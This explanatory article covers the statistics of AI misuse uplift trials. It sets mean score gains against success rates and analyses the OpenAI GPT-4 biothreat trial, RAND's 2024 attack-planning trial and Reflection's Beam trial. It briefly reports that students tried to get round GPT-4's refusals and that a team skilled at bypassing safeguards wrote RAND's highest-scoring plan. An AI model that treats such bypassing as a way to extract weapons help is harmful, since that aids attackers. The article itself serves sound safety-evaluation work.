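# Average score gains and the probability of success in AI misuse uplift trials

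## What an uplift trial measures, and why higher scores need not mean more successes

An uplift trial measures how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model helps people with a task. Researchers give all participants the same task, let only some of them use the model, and compare the results. In misuse trials, the task stands in for a dangerous activity, so participants plan, or try out under supervision, part of what a person would have to do to build a weapon or break into a computer network. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, wrote that the question behind one laboratory trial was whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory tasks that they could not otherwise do.

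Whether a person can succeed at the task is a yes-or-no question, but many trials report the difference between the average scores that expert graders gave to people with and without the model. A higher average need not mean more successes, because success depends on whether each person's score passes a cut-off. A model could add two points out of ten to everyone's score and still leave almost everyone below the cut-off, while a gain of half a point could be enough to move a fifth of the group above it.

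### Participants, graders and decisions

An uplift trial randomly assigns people to groups, called *arms*. People in the AI arm have the model, usually with the internet, and people in the control arm usually have the internet alone. Because the assignment is random, the control arm shows roughly how people in the AI arm would have done without the model.

Real attackers do not volunteer for uplift trials, so researchers recruit other people in their place. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such randomised controlled trials (RCTs) and discussed 16 studies with them, seven of which dealt with worst-case misuse. The median study had 110 participants. The interviewees described recruiting students, professionals and subject experts, whose motives differ from an attacker's. Some trials have narrow entry criteria. At Amazon, Gupta,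 Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, admitted people to the biology tasks only if they had passed at least one relevant college course and had not finished a degree in the field. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Researchers also run uplift trials outside those four fields. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges.

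When participants write a plan, experts score it against a rubric, ideally without knowing which arm of the trial it came from. Graders in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 10. Gupta and colleagues' graders used 11-point scales for some qualities, and for others they estimated the probability that a step would work. When participants do the task itself, in a lab or on a computer, observers can record how far each one got and who finished.

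AI developers publish safety policies with *capability thresholds*, the levels of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Trial results help them decide whether a model has reached one. The thresholds are vaguely worded. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares some of them. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and OpenAI's is one that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Another developer ties its threshold to "material uplift" in controlled trials, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks it down for not defining how much uplift is material.

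None of these phrases comes with a unit. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research institute GovAI, proposed thresholds that do. For help with planning, the threshold is an average score of 7 out of 9 from a panel of judges. For help in the laboratory, it is a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of science graduates who complete the task. Because the first is an average score and the second is a share of people, a trial that reports only one of these quantities can't show whether the other threshold has been met.

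### Gains, thresholds and risks

The *mean gain* is the average score in the AI arm minus the average score in the control arm. To count successes, a trial also needs a *success threshold*, the score or condition at which a plan or task counts as good enough to succeed. This threshold applies to one person's work, unlike a capability threshold, which applies to a model. The *crossing probability* is the probability that a participant reaches the success threshold. A trial estimates it as the share of participants in an arm who reach that threshold.

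There are two usual ways to compare crossing probabilities. The *risk difference* is the AI arm's probability minus the control arm's, in percentage points. The *risk ratio* is the AI arm's probability divided by the control arm's. If 2% of the control arm and 6% of the AI arm succeed, the risk difference is 4 points and the risk ratio is 3. The terms come from medicine, where the event is often an illness or a death, so "risk" can sound odd when the event is a success, but the calculations are the same. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023), a chapter of the standard handbook on combining medical trials, lists the mean difference among the measures for continuous outcomes such as scores, and the risk ratio and risk difference among those for outcomes with two possible values.

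### Where the extra successes come from

Call a participant's unaided score $S$ and the success threshold $T$, and suppose that the model adds the same $d$ points to everyone. Without the model a participant succeeds if $S \ge T$. With it, the participant succeeds if $S + d \ge T$, which is the same as $S \ge T - d$. People already at or above $T$ succeed either way, and people below $T - d$ fail either way. That leaves the strip in between:

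$$\text{risk difference} = P(T - d \le S < T)$$

The extra successes are exactly the *near-threshold participants*, those whose unaided score lay within $d$ points below the threshold. With a threshold of 8 and a gain of $d = 1$, someone who would have scored 7.4 now scores 8.4 and succeeds, while someone who would have scored 4 now scores 5 and still fails.

For a small mean gain $d$, the share of people in the strip is roughly $d \times f(T)$, where $f(T)$ is the density of unaided scores at the threshold $T$. That density depends entirely on who took part and how hard the task was, so two trials with the same $d$ can differ a thousandfold in successes.

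Researchers cannot identify individual near-threshold participants, because each person is in only one arm and nobody sees how that person would have scored in the other. Researchers instead estimate the share of such participants by subtracting one arm's success rate from the other's.

### Two groups on a ten-point scale

Put numbers on it. The scale runs from 0 to 10, the success threshold is 8, and scores in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation (SD) of 1, so that about two thirds of people fall within a point of their group's average. The share at or above the threshold is then

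$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and $\Phi$ the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a point. (A normal curve strictly runs past both ends of the scale. That does no harm here: anyone it places above 10 would score 10 and still count as a success.)

One group averages 3 without AI and gains 2 points, which moves its average from five standard deviations below the threshold to three below. Another group averages 7.5 without AI and gains only half a point, which brings its average to the threshold of 8.

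| | Group averaging 3 | Group averaging 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average with AI | 5 | 8 |
| Mean gain | 2 | 0.5 |
| Successes without AI | 0.00003% | 31% |
| Successes with AI | 0.13% | 50% |
| Risk difference | 0.13 points | 19 points |
| Risk ratio | about 4,700 | 1.6 |
| Extra successes per 10,000 people | 13 | about 1,900 |

The weaker group benefited four times as much as the stronger group by mean gain, and thousands of times as much by risk ratio. But by risk difference, the stronger group benefited about 140 times as much as the weaker one. Medical statisticians know this pattern well. Norton, Miller and colleagues (2012) proved in *Rank reversal in indirect comparisons* that ranking treatments by risk ratio, risk difference or odds ratio (which compares the odds of success) can give very different results. CONSORT (2025), the checklist for reporting randomised trials, accordingly includes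 both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes.

For the purpose of judging harm the measures are not on an equal footing. Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm from one kind of attack as a product:

$$E[H] = N \times P_{\text{success}} \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P_{\text{success}}$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the harm done by a success. If $N$ and $h$ stay fixed and AI changes only $P_{\text{success}}$, the added harm is $N \times h$ times the risk difference. The risk difference can therefore be used to calculate how many more successes to expect. A risk ratio can be used this way only if the baseline probability is also known, because a probability close enough to zero is still very small after a 4,700-fold increase.

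The ratio in this example has a further weakness, which is that nobody could ever measure it. The unaided crossing probability of the weaker group is about one in 3.5 million. A trial of ordinary size would see no successes in the control arm and most likely none in the AI arm either, which leaves zero divided by zero. (What it costs a trial to count successes at all is a question of statistical power, and drug trials have a long experience of it.)

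The weaker group still matters, because the number of extra successes is the risk difference times the number of people who try, and weak groups tend to be large. Righetti's risk model starts from about 150,000 people with a doctorate in laboratory biology and the means to attempt an attack, and about 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Almost no one in either population would ever want to attempt an attack, and neither population has the scores of the invented groups above. But with those head counts, a risk difference of 19 points among 150,000 people would mean about 29,000 more people able to succeed, and a risk difference of 0.13 points among 20 million would mean about 27,000. The totals are nearly equal even though the risk differences differ by a factor of 140. Trial results therefore need to be reported with a statement of whom the participants represent.

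The mean gain is a poor measure of present risk, but it is useful as a warning of future risk. Suppose a later model raises the weaker group's average by another 2 points, from 5 to 7. The group's success rate then rises from 0.13% to 16%. This model adds as much to the average as the first model did over the internet, but its effect on successes is more than a hundred times as large. Someone who tracked only successes would have seen almost no change with the first model, even though the average had already risen halfway from its internet-only level to 7.

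AI models working alone can also make more progress on average without finishing more often. Anterola and colleagues tabulate results from several evaluations on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps and never finished in 15 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished in 10. GPT-5.5 averaged 22 steps and finished 2 times out of 10. These results don't show how much AI helps people, and ten attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of zero from one in ten. Still, a five-step gain with no completions fits what the formula predicts when the whole distribution lies well short of the final step.

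### The same average with a wider spread

So far the model has changed everyone's score by the same amount, but it can also change the success rate without changing the average. If the average stays at 5 and the threshold at 8 while the standard deviation rises from 1 to 2, the threshold goes from three standard deviations above the average to one and a half. The success rate then rises from 0.13% to 6.7%, about fiftyfold, although the mean gain is zero.

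A model would widen the spread in this way if it helped some people a great deal and misled others. One interview by Paskov and colleagues gives some reason to expect uneven benefits. A researcher at an AI company thought that a complete novice with no experience of generative AI would show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. The average gain in a trial that included both kinds of participant would not describe either kind accurately.

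The average score can also rise while successes become less common. Suppose a group starts with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the model pulls everyone towards the same competent but unremarkable plan, so that the average rises to 6 and the standard deviation falls to 1. The success rate then falls from 6.7% to 2.3%, because the model has raised the lowest scores but also reduced the number of very high scores, which were the successes. Whether any real model has this effect is an empirical question that the mean gain alone cannot answer.

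(When the average lies above the threshold the effect of spread changes sign, and a wider spread means fewer successes. In misuse trials with novices that situation is rare, one hopes.)

### Success that rises smoothly with the score

A sharp threshold is a fiction. No plan that scores 7.9 is hopeless while one that scores 8.0 is sure to work. A more believable picture lets the probability of success climb gradually, and a common choice for the climb is the logistic curve:

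$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - 8)/0.5}}$$

The probability of success is 50% at a score of 8, the centre. The scale of 0.5 sets how steeply the probability rises, from 12% at a score of 7 to 88% at a score of 9. One can think of each attempt as having a sharp threshold for success, which varies between attempts with luck and circumstance.

A person who moves from 3 to 5 on this curve raises their probability of success from 0.005% to 0.25%, a gain of 0.24 percentage points. Another who moves from 7.5 to 8 raises it from 27% to 50%, a gain of 23 points. The second person's score rises by a quarter as much as the first's, but their probability of success rises by nearly a hundred times as much. This contrast remains even without a sharp threshold because the curve is nearly flat far below its centre and steep close to it.

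Those figures are for single people. Putting a group's average score into the curve gives the wrong success probability for the group. If a group averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the curve gives 0.25% at the average score, but the group's average success probability is 1.4%, more than five times as much, because the few people who score 7 or above raise it far out of proportion to their number. When the earlier comparison is redone with both the spread and the smooth curve, the group that moves from 3 to 5 gains 1.4 percentage points of success probability and the group that moves from 7.5 to 8 gains 15. The second group still gains more, but by a factor of about 11 instead of about 140.

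The change affects the weaker group's risk ratio much more, reducing it from about 4,700 to about 43. Neither figure is more correct, because each reflects a guess about how often very poor plans succeed anyway, and no trial has data on that. It seems wise not to base conclusions on a ratio whose baseline is that close to zero.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The formula for extra successes applies when everyone gains the same amount. When gains differ, the risk difference is the share of people whom the model lifts over the threshold minus the share whom it pushes below it. Some people may fall below the threshold because a fluent but wrong answer can spoil a plan that would have worked. Even if the distribution of unaided scores is known, the mean gain is then not enough to determine the risk difference, which also depends on who gained. A one-point gain can lift people who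 score 7 unaided over the threshold, but not people who score 2.

Averaging also treats the points of the scale as equally spaced, so that going from 2 to 3 counts as much as going from 7 to 8, but grading rubrics don't guarantee this. If a rubric's designers gave more marks for elementary steps, the mean gain among novices would grow even though nobody's work had improved. The number of people at or above the success threshold would not change, because counting them requires only that better work gets a higher score. A *floor effect* causes the opposite problem. When many participants get the lowest mark, the scores hide the differences between them, and a real improvement may not register at all.

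The calculations above also assume a fixed number of attempts. In a trial, researchers fix this number by recruiting a set number of people. Outside the trial, AI may also increase the number of attempts or the harm that each success does, as Anterola and colleagues allow in their model. Even a perfect estimate of the risk difference would leave out both effects, because it measures only the change in the probability that an attempt succeeds.

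The control arm has to show what people can do without AI, which has become hard to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of this kind, notes that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that participants may turn to commercial AI tools after hours. If AI helps the control arm, both the mean gain and the risk difference come out too small.

The most important assumption is that the score tracks real success. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) discusses this as construct validity, or whether a measure captures what it is meant to. This is a particular concern with AI, because a model can raise scores through fluency and length. In that case, the trial shows that scores went up but cannot show that people became more capable. Using a threshold does not solve the problem. If plans written with AI and graded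 8 work less often than plans written without it and graded 8, then counting the people who score 8 or above overstates the AI arm's success, just as the average does.

A second difficulty is that graders combine many steps into a single score. In most of these tasks, one failed step makes the whole attempt fail, so the probability of success is the product of each step's probability of working, given that the earlier ones worked. If each of a plan's five steps has an 80% chance of working, the plan succeeds 33% of the time. A plan with four certain steps and one impossible step never succeeds, even though its average over the steps is also 80%. OpenAI's graders partly addressed this by giving participants who missed a preliminary step no points for the more advanced steps in that section.

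Even a score that accounts for the whole chain of steps measures only a written answer. OpenAI acknowledged that its tasks tested access to information, and that carrying out the physical work might be a sizable separate obstacle. It also noted that, in principle, only a full 10 for accuracy indicates successful execution of a step. Any lower pass mark is a judgement about how close to complete an answer must be to cause concern.

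## OpenAI's GPT-4 trial of 2024: averages and counts above a pass mark, side by side

In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 that used the same answers to compare both average scores and the number of people who reached a pass mark. Readers can therefore compare the mean gain with the gain in passes, which few early trials allow. The trial is now dated. GPT-4 had no web browsing or other tools in it, and since July 2025 OpenAI has treated its leading models as having reached its "High" capability threshold for biology, at first as a precaution.

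### Four groups of 25

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, making four groups of 25.

Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, divided the making of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and wrote one task for each. Every participant attempted all five tasks in a random order. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so nobody could combine the answers into one plan. Participants had up to five hours and typically finished in about three.

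An expert from Gryphon scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing whether its writer had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI checked them with a model. Accuracy measured whether the answer contained all the key steps, and completeness measured whether it contained the practical details those steps depend on. The graders also scored innovation, and OpenAI recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

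People in the AI arm could ignore GPT-4, and some did. The trial therefore measured the effect of having access to the model, which may be smaller than the effect of using it. OpenAI defended this design by arguing that a real attacker might also underrate the tool.

### The average gains

GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and their completeness by 0.82. The students' gains were 0.25 and 0.41. Innovation scores were low in every group, and access to GPT-4 neither saved time nor made the tasks feel easier.

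OpenAI was cautious about the gain in completeness because language models write long answers full of relevant detail, while people searching the web may not write down every important detail they find. Some of the gain could therefore reflect participants writing more rather than finding more information.

None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests. It had run a separate one-sided t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, for each measure, task and cohort. That many tests will produce a few false alarms by chance, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% cut-off for significance by the number of tests. OpenAI did not state its corrected cut-off, but five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons, which would give a cut-off of 0.1%. With 25 people in each arm, a difference of about 0.47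 standard deviations is enough to reach the 5% cut-off, while the 0.1% cut-off requires about 0.92, roughly twice as much.

OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, and so had not needed to correct for multiple comparisons. It did not specify whether this was true of the experts, the students or both together.

### Counting scores of 8 or more

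To find out whether the gains mattered in practice, OpenAI set an accuracy score of 8 as the threshold for increased concern and counted the people in each arm who reached it. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it. OpenAI compared the counts using Barnard's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large between two small groups, and again found no statistically significant differences.

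According to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who published a critique of the trial in February 2024, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8 on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 with only the internet. The risk difference is 12 percentage points and the risk ratio is 4, but only five experts reached the mark. If the same five would have reached 8 with or without GPT-4, random assignment would still have put four or more of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

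OpenAI also compared the arms on the number of tasks on which each person scored 8 or more. Among experts the effect was moderately large but not significant. Total accuracy, from the same trial and grading, was significant when tested alone. Counting passes treats a 3 and a 7 as the same result, and losing that information makes a real effect harder to detect.

### A larger gain or a better start

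GPT-4 increased passes more among the experts than among the students, few of whom reached the pass mark of 8. The experts' average gain was larger, but they may also have started closer to the pass mark, and either difference would produce more passes.

OpenAI's results suggest that both played a part. With GPT-4, the students matched the experts who had only the internet in magnification and formulation, so the unaided students must have scored lower than the unaided experts on those two tasks. The gap was probably not large. The students gained an average of 0.25 points per task over five tasks, or 1.25 points in total. Unless GPT-4 lowered their scores on the other three tasks, their gains in magnification and formulation averaged at most about 0.6 points.

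A bell curve fitted to the formulation counts gives a rough idea of how much each cause could matter. The fit assumes that the experts' scores had the same spread in both arms, and that GPT-4 raised their average on this task by 0.88 points, as it did over the five tasks together. Pass rates of 4% and 16% then imply that the unaided experts averaged about 6.0, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. The table applies the experts' gain and the students' gain to that average and to an average half a point lower.

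| | Unaided average of 6.0 | Unaided average of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.88 (experts) | 4% to 16%: 12 points | 1.5% to 7.7%: 6 points |
| Gain of 0.25 (students) | 4% to 6.2%: 2 points | 1.5% to 2.5%: 1 point |

Reducing the gain from 0.88 to 0.25 removes about four fifths of the extra passes, and starting half a point lower removes about half. On these assumptions, the larger gain mattered more than the better start. But the curve is based on the scores of five people, so the table illustrates how the two causes combine and is not an estimate of either.

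The experts' larger gain may have had little to do with their expertise. OpenAI gave the experts a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and gave the students the standard version, which could refuse. Students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get round the refusals. An automatic search for refusal phrases found them in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to look for refusals and technical errors together, it found 28 affected responses among students and 17 among experts, a narrower gap.

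The cohorts also differed in how often they used language models. About half the students used them every day, while very few of the experts did. The students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts. Random assignment supports comparing the two arms within each cohort, but not comparing one cohort with the other. Because only the experts had the version that did not refuse, the trial can't show how much a student would have gained from it.

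### What depends on the mark

OpenAI chose 8 as the pass mark because it thought scores close to 10 also deserved concern, although it said that only a 10 represented successful completion in principle. That is sensible for a warning system, since a person who is nearly there might succeed with more time or help. But it means the counts at 8 show how many answers were worrying, and nobody knows what share of those would have worked.

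OpenAI repeated the analysis with pass marks of 7, 9 and 10. The results at 7 were much like those at 8: more experts passed with GPT-4 than without it, but the difference was not significant. The trial was least informative at 9 and 10, the scores closest to success, because very few people scored that high on any task except ideation.

The curve fitted to the formulation counts shows how the measures of uplift change with the pass mark. In every row of the table below, GPT-4 adds 0.88 points to the average.

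| Pass mark | Passes without GPT-4 | Passes with GPT-4 | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19% | 45% | 26 points | 2.4 |
| 8 | 4% | 16% | 12 points | 4 |
| 9 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 2.7 points | 7 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.3 points | 13 |

Only the row for 8 comes from real counts. As the pass mark rises, the risk difference shrinks and the risk ratio grows, so someone who wanted the effect to look large could quote the difference at 7 or the ratio at 10. Based on the curve, the expected number of people scoring 10 in a group of 25 with GPT-4 is below 0.1. No statistical test could have made a comparison at that mark informative with so few participants.

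OpenAI gave no credit for later steps once a participant had missed an early one, which makes a pass at any mark harder to interpret. In a section with five ordered steps worth two points each, someone who missed only the last step would get eight points, while someone who missed only the first would get none. Neither answer would work as written, since each lacks a step. Walsh (2024), in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that a person who slipped early and got everything else right would score much like a person who got nothing right. OpenAI applied the rule section by section, so the effect on a whole task may have been less drastic.

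The rule treats early failures realistically, but it weakens the link between a person's score and how close they are to success. In the invented example, a model that supplied the missing first step would raise the score by ten points, while help with four later steps would add nothing if the first were still missing. The person with no points needs only one correction, which a colleague or a better model might provide, yet they score the same as someone who knows nothing. The rule may therefore hide some of the people who would gain most from a little help. It also makes scores bunch and jump in a way that a smooth bell curve does not capture. Walsh recommended looking at which steps people missed and why, which would help to separate those who needed one correction from those who needed many.

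### The dispute over significance

Marcus was responding to reassuring press reports about the trial. He objected mainly to the Bonferroni correction, which he argued exists to stop researchers from trying many unrelated comparisons and reporting whichever one happens to look impressive. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and should have tested that directly. According to OpenAI's own footnote, the result would have been significant.

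Marcus also passed on a colleague's prediction that a single analysis combining the measures would find a very strong effect, since nine of the ten comparisons between arms went in the same direction. OpenAI had made the raw data available, but Marcus reported no new test, so his argument depends on the footnote. The appendix names the tests OpenAI used, though Marcus complained that OpenAI had not named them. It also reports that the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages, gave the same results.

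Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural thing to test. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than it needs to be when the tests overlap, as they do when the same people complete all five tasks. But OpenAI had collected four other measures in two cohorts, and it didn't describe any advance plan to make total accuracy the main test. Choosing that measure after seeing the results is a mild version of what the correction guards against. The uncorrected result is a reason to suspect a real effect among participants like these, but it is weak support for claiming one. Marcus's proposal to repeat the trial with more experts and a single test registered in advance seems right.

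Walsh summarised the objection by writing that the results would have been significant without the correction. His claim is broader than OpenAI's footnote, which covers only total accuracy, not the separate tasks or the counts above the mark. He also correctly noted that differences of the same size could have been significant with many more participants, though a larger trial might equally have found smaller differences.

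Marcus's second statistical argument did not depend on the correction. The experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would have a probability of one in 32 if each task were an independent coin toss. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If chance had put a few stronger biologists in the AI arm, that arm would have tended to lead on every task, so a lead on all five is more likely to occur by chance than one in 32.

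He concluded too readily that experts were four times as likely to succeed at the formulation task with GPT-4. Four experts reached 8 with GPT-4 and one did without it. If those counts had been three and two, the ratio would have been 1.5. A score of 8 also did not count as success on OpenAI's own scale. He thought the students gave less cause for worry because few of them reached 8, but the students, unlike the experts, used a version of GPT-4 that could refuse. Their low numbers therefore don't show what students could do with a model that answered everything.

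Marcus was sceptical of using any pass mark because each participant worked alone for a few hours on an artificial exercise. A determined group could spend months, share the work and learn from its mistakes, so a person who stops at 6 in the trial might be part of a group that gets much further. Nobody knows how a score of 8 in the trial relates to what would matter outside it. The same doubt applies to the average, since it comes from the same exercise.

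OpenAI itself had reservations about significance tests. It wrote that many modern statistical methods aim to keep false positives rare, but that in a test for dangerous capability a false negative could do much more harm. It had designed the trial as a "tripwire", meant to warn when a model starts to increase access to dangerous information. A false positive might lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards, while a false negative might lead it to release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

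On formulation, the pass rate was 12 percentage points higher with GPT-4, a difference that was not statistically significant. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points lower to about 31 points higher, so the data are compatible with no effect, but also with GPT-4 enabling nearly a third of such experts to pass who otherwise would not. A developer worried about false negatives would want to see that upper end, which is missing if the result is reported only as "not significant". RAND's trial, published the same month, had found no benefit from AI in attack planning. OpenAI suggested the conclusions might differ partly because it used a model without refusals.

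### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In OpenAI's next trial, reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), researchers randomly assigned both experts and novices to one of three arms: the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o that did not refuse. This design can separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals. The earlier trial had mixed the two, which was the main obstacle to comparing its cohorts. OpenAI published pass rates in a chart, without explaining in the text what score counted as a pass, and classified the model's biological risk as low. Unlike in the earlier trial, it did not report average gains alongside the pass rates.

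By August 2025 OpenAI was also testing models on questions about the same five stages without human participants. In the tests described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another model graded the answers, after researchers had checked its agreement with a biosecurity expert. OpenAI concluded that the versions trained not to refuse seemed able to bring together relevant information across all five stages. Such a test avoids the cost of recruiting and supervising a hundred people, but it has no control arm, so it cannot measure a mean gain or a risk difference for the people who might use the model.

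## Trials in which almost no plan came close: RAND 2024 and Reflection 2026

A few participants in OpenAI's trial were at the pass mark, but in two other trials almost nobody came near success. In a trial that the research organisation RAND published in January 2024, every team's plan fell well short of workable. In a trial published in November 2026 by Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models that anyone can download and modify, 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. Both organisations concluded that AI had made no material difference, but their data support that conclusion less firmly than the number of failures suggests.

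### RAND's fifteen teams

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams of three researchers play hostile groups planning a biological attack. The main trial had twelve teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had language model A, and one also had language model B. RAND did not name the models, which dated from summer 2023 and had their safeguards in place. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone familiar with language models. Teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

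Four biology experts graded each plan's biological feasibility from 1 to 9, and four security experts graded its operational feasibility on the same scale. RAND labelled scores of 1 to 3 "untenable", 4 to 6 "problematic" and 7 to 9 "satisfactory". The experts first graded alone, then met for two days to hear the reasons behind the highest and lowest grades, and then graded again.

RAND combined the two grades into a viability score by multiplying them and taking the square root (the geometric mean). Grades of 3 and 3 give a viability of 3, while grades of 5 and 1 give only 2.2, although both pairs have the same ordinary average. An attack needs both parts to work, so a plan with one very weak part should score low. One team got 4.5 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability of 2.37.

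| | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points below the four teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. When RAND tested each model separately, neither model's teams scored significantly differently from the teams with only the internet.

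RAND ran three extra teams, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third consisted of people skilled at getting around models' safeguards. It scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams, but only four experts graded its plan, and they did not hold the meeting that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put this team below the 5.11 in the table.

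### Equal averages and no workable plans

None of the fifteen plans reached the "satisfactory" range. This result and the lack of a difference in averages could each have been true without the other.

Suppose a model had raised the average score by one point, from 3.52 to 4.52, which is about the smallest difference RAND's sample could detect. Scores within each arm had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so if they followed a bell curve, only about 0.3% of plans would have scored 7 or above. RAND would have reported a significant gain and, almost certainly, no satisfactory plans. If both arms had instead averaged 6.5, RAND would have found no difference in averages, but several teams in each arm would probably have written satisfactory plans.

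The absence of satisfactory plans matters more for present risk than the equal averages do, because it limits how much risk the model can be adding, and equal averages don't. The risk difference can't exceed the AI arm's crossing probability, since the control arm's crossing probability can't be less than zero. So if teams with a model almost never write a workable plan, the model can't be adding many.

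The averages are more useful as an early warning, but RAND's trial was too small to exclude a real gain. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.25 to +0.8 points for the mean gain with a model. Mouton and colleagues estimated that confirming a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams, though their scores imply closer to sixteen times as many.

The trial was also too small to show whether the models affected the spread of scores. Scores varied more among teams with a model (a standard deviation of 0.99) than among teams without one (0.58), and teams with a model wrote both the best and the worst of the twelve plans. But twice as many teams had a model as did not, so the best and worst plans would both come from teams with a model about 42% of the time by chance.

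The four internet-only teams scored between 2.99 and 4.32, a gap six times the difference between the arms. RAND concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model, and Walsh agreed. As with OpenAI's trial, he suggested comparing the reasons for failure, since a model might remove one of them without making any plan workable.

RAND acknowledged that its participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, and that the exercise itself may have prevented anyone from producing a viable plan. Either problem could have led to a null result regardless of what the models could do. Model A also refused many detailed questions, while model B gave some wrong answers and its users lost time checking them. The result therefore describes two restricted models from 2023. RAND later published a very different assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models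 Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

### Reflection's twenty novices

Reflection ran its trial to help decide whether its first open-weight model, Beam, was safe to release. It published the weights on 16 October 2026 (Deutscher, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, 2026) and the trial results on 5 November.

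According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the participants had no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Aliases concealed which model was which. Each person worked alone for five hours on a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help only from the assigned model. Reflection excluded a twenty-first person who did not finish. It did not state how it assigned people to the models.

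An expert graded the plans against 14 indicators, each marked pass or fail and weighted by importance. The indicators made up 80% of the final score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the stages in order.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants scoring zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |

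One person accounted for most of the difference. The ten Kimi users averaged 6.6, which makes a total of about 66 points, and one of them scored 56. The other nine scored about 10 points in total, an average of about 1.1. Eight of those nine scored zero, so the remaining user must have scored all 10. By the same reasoning, Beam's only non-zero score must have been about 4. Leaving out the top scorer reduces the gap between the averages from 6.2 points to about 0.7.

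Reflection stated that the result was not statistically significant. Even if each of the twenty people would have scored the same with either model, random assignment would have put the two highest scorers in the Kimi group about 24% of the time. That probability would be the same if the top scorer had got 100 instead of 56.

### Scores on the floor

Reflection's trial has a severe floor effect, with seventeen people getting the same score. Each indicator was pass or fail, so someone who got halfway to meeting all of them would have scored zero, the same as someone who wrote nothing useful.

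A floor on scores can make a large improvement look small. Suppose people's underlying ability at the task averages −2 without AI, with a standard deviation of 1, and the rubric records anything below zero as zero. If AI raises everyone's ability by one point, the average recorded score rises by only 0.07 points, because most people are still below zero. The share scoring above zero rises from 2% to 16%. With ten people in each group, typically nobody would score above zero without AI and one or two would with it, which is hard to distinguish from Reflection's actual result.

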